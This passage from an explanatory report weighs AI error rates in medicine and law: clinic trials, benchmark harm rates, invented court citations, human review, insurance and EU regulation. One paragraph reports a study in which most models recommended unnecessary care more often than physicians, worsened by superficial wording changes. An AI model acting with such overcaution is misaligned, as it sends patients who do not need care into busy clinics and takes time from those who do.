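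*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial, which measured recovery among 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. According to the medical reference service epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool still found better diagnoses and treatment plans among those who did. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate.

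The trial doesn't rule out a benefit for patients. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and it would be slightly wider because the trial assigned clinicians rather than patients. A 16% fall from 2.0% would be 0.3 points, which the trial was too small to rule out. Many of the patients may also have had illnesses that get better by themselves, in which case correcting an error often wouldn't change the outcome.

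In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on harder questions, based on real requests from general doctors to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated how much harm would come from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. In results updated in 2026, following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

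The worst system made more than eight times as many errors as the best. If errors halved every year, it would take about three years to close that gap, so choosing the right system can reduce errors more than waiting for the next one. Tools that look up medical sources before answering made the fewest errors. Some of the measured omissions may not be real mistakes, because the automated marker was strict about actions that an answer implied but didn't state.

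The study also included a randomised comparison with 101 American doctors, who wrote plans for the same kinds of cases. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. These were written cases from outpatient care, so the result doesn't show that a model could replace a doctor who examines patients.

Doctors still make some decisions better than models do. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared how models and physicians judged whether patients could manage at home, needed to see a doctor, or needed scarce medical resources. Physicians rarely made harmful choices or recommended unnecessary care. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often, and superficial changes to a patient's description often made this worse. Such caution could fill a busy clinic with people who don't need to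 be there, even though it might look safe in a single case.

### Invented citations in court

In law, the best-known failures are citations of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

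The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. From the first quarter to the third, new cases fell at a rate of about 1.5-fold a year, much more slowly than prices.

However, these counts are a poor measure of the error rate. More lawyers now use AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Mistakes per use have therefore probably fallen faster than the number of cases. But Charlotin counts only cases in which a court dealt with the problem, so he misses invented citations that nobody noticed.

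Recent quarters may also be incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. The database has since grown by about 1,620 cases, but the quarterly figures for that period add up to 1,390. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases, so he may later find more cases from 2026.

Invented citations are easy to catch. Hicks describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that checks citations against its collection of more than 18 million. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations and misstated rulings. Avoiding even a 1% risk of having to pay that amount would be worth up to $100, and a few minutes of checking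 costs far less.

Other legal errors take careful reading to catch. A model may cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned, or concede a point that the client could have won. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made the last two mistakes. Searching real documents doesn't solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools with built-in search. If models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, a drop in court decisions about fake citations will make the improvement look larger than it is.

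### How well do people catch mistakes?

People often miss errors that would be easy to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint moderators and journal staff and reviewers caught only a fraction of them. The licensed lawyers in Charlotin's database also had a professional duty to check their filings.

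People also miss good advice. In Wu and colleagues' trial, doctors often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included everything the model suggested, their plans would have outscored both the answers they actually gave and the model's. The doctors exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model. The first version of Penda's tool had a similar problem, because clinicians had to ask for its advice and used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically and required clinicians to acknowledge the most serious warnings.

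Review may become less effective as models improve. If mistakes fall from one case in ten to one in a thousand, reviewers have less reason to stay alert and may start approving everything. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 50%. Uncaught errors then rise from 0.4% to 0.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues warn about this kind of overreliance, although their trial measured whether doctors used good advice, not whether they rejected bad advice.

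We can't assume that a human reviewer will catch a fixed share of errors. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate how likely pilots or maintenance staff are to make mistakes. Instead, it asks manufacturers to show that people will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time. A hospital could test its own reviewers by inserting known errors into a sample of cases and counting how many they find.

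A second model can also act as the reviewer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work. But adding a reviewer sometimes made results worse, and improvement depended on a strong model checking the final answer.

### Ways to limit the harm

Organisations that don't trust a model to work alone have several options.

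| Option | How it reduces the cost of errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | A professional can reject bad advice | People may ignore good advice or accept bad advice |
| Automating only what software can check | Software rejects wrong results before anyone uses them | Judgement and missing information remain unchecked |
| Abstention and referral | Experts handle the uncertain cases | The model may be confident and wrong |
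| Insurance | Spreads the loss, and may reward safer systems | One fault can cause many claims at once |
| Certification | Keeps systems that fall short off the market | Approval can take longer than a model stays current |

Using a model as an assistant suits work that a professional would do anyway. At Penda, for example, the model adds a check without replacing an existing one. Princeton researchers similarly argue that moderate reliability may be enough when people review the output, but not when an agent acts alone.

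It makes sense to refer a case to an expert when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the expert's fee. If an expert charges $20 and makes no mistakes, and an error costs $500, the model should refer any case it has more than a 4% chance of getting wrong, and cheaper inference hardly changes that threshold.

Insurance doesn't reduce errors by itself. With a 1% error rate and a $500 loss per error, an insurer has to charge at least $5 a case, 100 times the price of inference in the first example. The insurer could encourage safety by charging less for more reliable systems, but it would need the same evidence about rare failures that regulators need. It would also have to prepare for many claims at once, because a single fault may affect thousands of customers who use the same model.

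The European Union's AI Act is closer to certification. Article 15 requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state that level in the instructions, along with the metrics they used. Article 14 requires human oversight and warns that people may rely too much on a system's output. Unlike the aviation guidelines, the Act sets no maximum error rate, so "appropriate" could mean very different things for different products.

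An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in some regulated products. The list includes tools that help courts research and interpret the law, but not tools lawyers use to draft filings, so it would not cover most of the invented citations in Charlotin's database. By August 2028, an error rate that halves every year will have fallen about threefold, while a price that falls fivefold a year will have fallen about 15-fold. Many more organisations may then be able to afford these systems, while the systems' error rates may still be well above what high-stakes work requires.

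### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a more reliable model also has a cost if people are making more mistakes without it:

cost of waiting = number of cases × (current error rate − error rate with the model) × loss per error

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. That estimate implies about 400,000 visits a year, so collecting 300,000 test cases would take Penda about nine months. If Penda had withheld the tool from clinicians during those months, about 16,500 visits would have included a diagnostic error that the tool could have prevented. The harm to patients may have been small, given the trial's results on treatment failure.

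For some patients, though, it could be very large. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted the clinician, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. One case can't show how often this happens, and a full account would also include any patients whom the tool's advice harmed. Korom and colleagues found no such patients in Penda's safety reports.

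A clinic usually has little reason to wait for a better model next year, because it can adopt the current one and upgrade later. Waiting makes more sense if switching is expensive or a mistake could cause large-scale, irreversible harm. Using a model as an assistant first also produces evidence about its errors while a professional still makes the decisions. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that started with a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

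How reliable a model needs to be depends partly on what it would replace. Flying is already so safe that a new system causing one fatal crash per 100,000 flights would be a disaster. In a clinic where about a third of visits include a diagnostic error, a tool that gives bad advice 1% of the time could still make care much safer.
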